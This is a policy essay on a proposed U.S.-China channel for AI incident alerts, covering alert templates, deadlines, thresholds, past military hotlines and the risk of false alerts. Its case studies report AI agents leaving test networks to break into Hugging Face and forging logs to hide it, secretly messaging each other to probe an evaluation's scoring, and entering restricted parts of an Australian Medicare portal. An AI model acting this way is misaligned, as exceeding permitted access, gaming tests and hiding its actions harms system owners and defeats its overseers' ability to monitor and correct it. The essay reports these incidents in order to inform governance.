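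Written messages would help with this. IAPS's *Operationalizing U.S.-China AI Incident Notification*, a memo from the think tank where Elmgren and Koh work, recommends a standard text template. A text arrives even if officials won't answer the telephone, and engineers can translate it carefully. It is also easier to authenticate than a call, because AI can imitate an official's voice. The governments should exchange cryptographic keys in person and sign every message with them. The recipient would check the signature and confirm receipt through a second route, such as the embassy.

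Neither government has announced a deadline. A reasonable one would give a company 24 hours to tell its own government after finding that its system had probably entered computers in the other country. That government would then have another 24 hours to alert the other. The recipient would acknowledge the alert within two hours, even if nobody there understood it yet. The sender would then provide daily updates until both sides agreed that the danger had passed.

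Triolo thinks the channel's survival during periods of tension will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Each government could promise to use alerts only for defence, and not as evidence for sanctions or in propaganda. Since such promises are easy to break, the sender should also leave out anything that would seriously harm it if misused. It should describe the traces of a break-in without explaining how to repeat it, for the same reason that Microsoft stopped sending attack code to Chinese security firms.

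### A one-page alert

The following draft concerns an invented accident in which an American developer's agents enter a Chinese software company's servers.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Message | US-2027-03, first alert, sent 14 March 2027, 09:20 UTC; please acknowledge by 11:20 |
| Type | Accident during testing (the alternatives are theft of a model, criminal misuse, unknown, and a question to the other side) |
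| Event | AI agents left their test network and entered servers in Hangzhou |
| Timing | Began 11 March; discovered 13 March, 15:00 |
| Current state | Developer stopped all known agents on 13 March at 22:40; a copy may remain on the servers |
| How to recognise it | Four internet addresses, two file names |
| Known harm | Agents copied passwords; no damage found |
| Confidence | High about the origin, low about the full list of affected computers |
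| Suggested action | Change passwords, keep the logs, look for the two files |
| Government involvement | None known; inquiry continues |
| Next message | By 15 March, 09:20 |

The draft omits the names of the developer and the model, the number of agents involved, and the flaw they used. Beijing could probably guess the developer from the internet addresses, but it needs the addresses to search its own networks. The entry on confidence matters because a first alert will often contain mistakes, and a government that has admitted uncertainty can correct them without seeming to change its story.

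The victim of a break-in may notice it long before the developer does, so one type of message should let the victim's government describe what it has found and ask whether the other side recognises it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The company Hugging Face hosts open-weight models, including many from China. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into its systems during an evaluation and forged logs to hide what they had done. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring program worked.

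The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company realised only on 20 July that the agents were probably its own. Its records contained earlier clues, such as the messages between agents, but nobody had connected them.

Hugging Face is an American company, so the obvious reason to warn Beijing would have been that an intruder might have altered the Chinese models on its site. The case for an alert would have been stronger if the servers had been in China. Under the deadlines suggested above, Beijing would have received an alert by 22 July, nine days after the attack ended. Seven of those days were due to OpenAI's delay in recognising its own agents. Only a few developers were capable of running such agents, so Washington could have shortened the delay by asking each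 of them on 16 July.

Without an alert, Chinese investigators would have found a coordinated break-in, forged logs and traffic from the United States, and could reasonably have concluded that an American intelligence agency was responsible. An alert would have confirmed that an American company had AI agents capable of such an attack, but anyone studying the damage could have worked out most of that.

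### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened files on a portal for Australian Medicare statistics. According to EconoTimes, the agent was in an internal training and evaluation exercise when it entered parts of the service that were not open to the public. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. The Australian government learned of the intrusion on 10 September, 84 days later.

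How late the warning was depends on when OpenAI noticed the intrusion, which is unclear. If it noticed on the day of the intrusion, the warning was due by 20 June and arrived 82 days late. If it found the intrusion on 20 July, when it traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, the warning was 50 days late. If it found out only in the two days before the warning, it met the deadline. A deadline that runs from discovery therefore favours companies that don't check their logs. Companies should also be required to search for incidents, for example by reviewing all recent agent activity within a week of any escape.

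Australia is a close ally with every diplomatic channel to Washington open, and it still waited 84 days. A better hotline between the governments would not have helped unless OpenAI had told one of them. The planned channel would not have covered Australia anyway. It would not have covered Germany either, where, according to Chen, a swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked a website in the spring and used it as a message board. Elmgren and Koh want to keep the channel bilateral because a small group can agree more easily, but this means other countries will depend on the developer or its government to inform them.

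If the portal had belonged to China's health insurance system, Beijing would have seen an American company enter a government database and say nothing for almost three months, and an explanation in September would have sounded like an excuse.

The choice of definition matters a great deal here. The table applies each proposed threshold to the two cases, supposing that both victims were Chinese:

| Threshold | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
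|---|---|---|
| An agent gains unauthorised access (Triolo) | Alert | Alert |
| Serious physical or economic harm (Chan) | Probably no alert | No alert |
| Danger to life or property that needs an urgent, large-scale response (Elmgren and Koh) | Doubtful | No alert |

The two stricter thresholds would spare officials many trivial messages, but they could also exclude the sort of accident that prompted calls for a channel. The lowest threshold would cover those accidents, but also every case of an agent accidentally entering a badly protected website. A compromise would require an urgent alert when an agent enters a government system or essential service, or when it may still be active, even if it has done no visible harm. Minor cases could go into a monthly list. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) similarly distinguishes the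 continuous exchange of safety knowledge from formal reports of particular incidents.

### What happened to the military hotlines

The United States and China already have emergency lines, but their record is discouraging. Elmgren and Koh recount that calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and again in 2001, when an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan. China left a second line, the Defense Telephone Link, dormant in 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and again in 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. It never formally suspended the link, but cancelled related military talks and let the line go quiet to show its displeasure.

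Calls on the Defense Telephone Link also require 48 hours' notice. If officials had requested one when the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, the call would have taken place on 13 July, as the attack ended.

Military contacts resume when relations improve. At Woodside in 2023, the United States and China pledged to restart the military talks that China had suspended (Carnegie Endowment, 2023). In November 2026, their defence officials met for two days in Washington to discuss crisis communication, and a separate group met in Shanghai to discuss dangerous encounters at sea (The Korea Times, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026). A memorandum on preventing accidents was still unfinished, partly because American officials disagreed about it.

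The maritime talks are the more hopeful precedent. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, recommends a standing AI dialogue informed by them, because such talks last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides get something useful from attending. Elmgren and Koh similarly want routine messages in quiet times. Officials who exchange a test message every week would notice within days if the other side stopped answering, instead of finding out in an emergency. Beijing could still go silent in protest, but its silence would be easier to notice.

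### Silence, deception and mistaken attacks

A government may also choose not to send an alert because doing so means admitting that something went wrong. An American company that reports a break-in by its AI agents risks lawsuits and investigations. A Chinese company might expect new American sanctions, particularly if the alert revealed that it had more advanced models or more chips than Washington thought. If thieves steal a model's parameters, a warning reveals to the rival that the developer's defences are weak and that copies are in circulation. Describing the incident's effects instead of the model's abilities can reduce these fears but not remove them. Governments are most likely to warn each other when the victim would soon discover the incident anyway.

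Some alerts may be lies. A state that had attacked a power company could claim that an AI agent had escaped from a laboratory, and ask for patience while its hackers finished their work. A state could also invent an incident to make its rival shut down an important data center, or to learn which intrusions the rival's defences can detect. The recipient should therefore respond to a first alert only with steps that are reversible and cause little disruption, such as changing passwords. It should not have to tell the sender what it finds. An alert should never excuse the sender from responsibility for damage, because spy agencies could then use false alerts to escape blame for their attacks.

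Honest mistakes may be harder to deal with. Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how one government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. A signed message proves who sent it, but not that the sender is telling the truth about its intentions. The sender can make its account more believable by acting against its own interest, for example by stopping other agents from the same developer or handing over internet addresses that expose them. A warning that arrives before the victim has noticed anything is also more convincing than one that follows an accusation.

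Elmgren and Koh would leave attacks attributed to a state to other diplomatic contacts. This is sensible once investigators know who was responsible, but finding out may take weeks. The channel would therefore have to accept messages about incidents of unknown origin, and officials could move a case elsewhere once the evidence pointed to a government. If the intrusion is into nuclear command systems, governments should not wait to decide which channel should handle it. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that communication about such an intrusion should quickly reach both leaders.

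### A start or a ceiling?

Supporters mostly defend the channel as a modest first step. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Chen that sharing observations and monitoring AI incidents together would be an important starting point. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would accept even less at first, a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends a regular exchange between technical experts in which neither side has to make concessions to get the other's cooperation.

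Chris McGuire thinks the September summit may have come close to the limit of what relations allow, but he does not reject the channel and accepts that talking could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. Chan also supports limited exchanges but thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. The sociologist Sheila Jasanoff told the Los Angeles Times that she did not expect Beijing to welcome a discussion that drew attention to its spying. Elmgren and Koh report an American worry that China will demand concessions in return for taking part, as it has with earlier arrangements. They think the best protection is for both governments to fear the same accidents, because then neither would be doing the other a favour.

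McGuire is probably right about the limit, at least while Washington is tightening chip controls and Beijing is threatening to retaliate. But that limit is a weak argument against an incident channel, because the channel requires no inspections, shared models or limits on either country's developers. A stronger objection is that a channel could be worse than none if officials relied on it in a crisis and nobody answered.

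Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that a key test of the summits was whether their agreements became working arrangements. The two governments could easily test whether a warning channel works. Before or soon after the meeting in Miami, each could name an office, exchange cryptographic keys with the other and send it a test message at an unannounced hour. If an answer took two days, the channel would not be ready for an attack like the one on Hugging Face.
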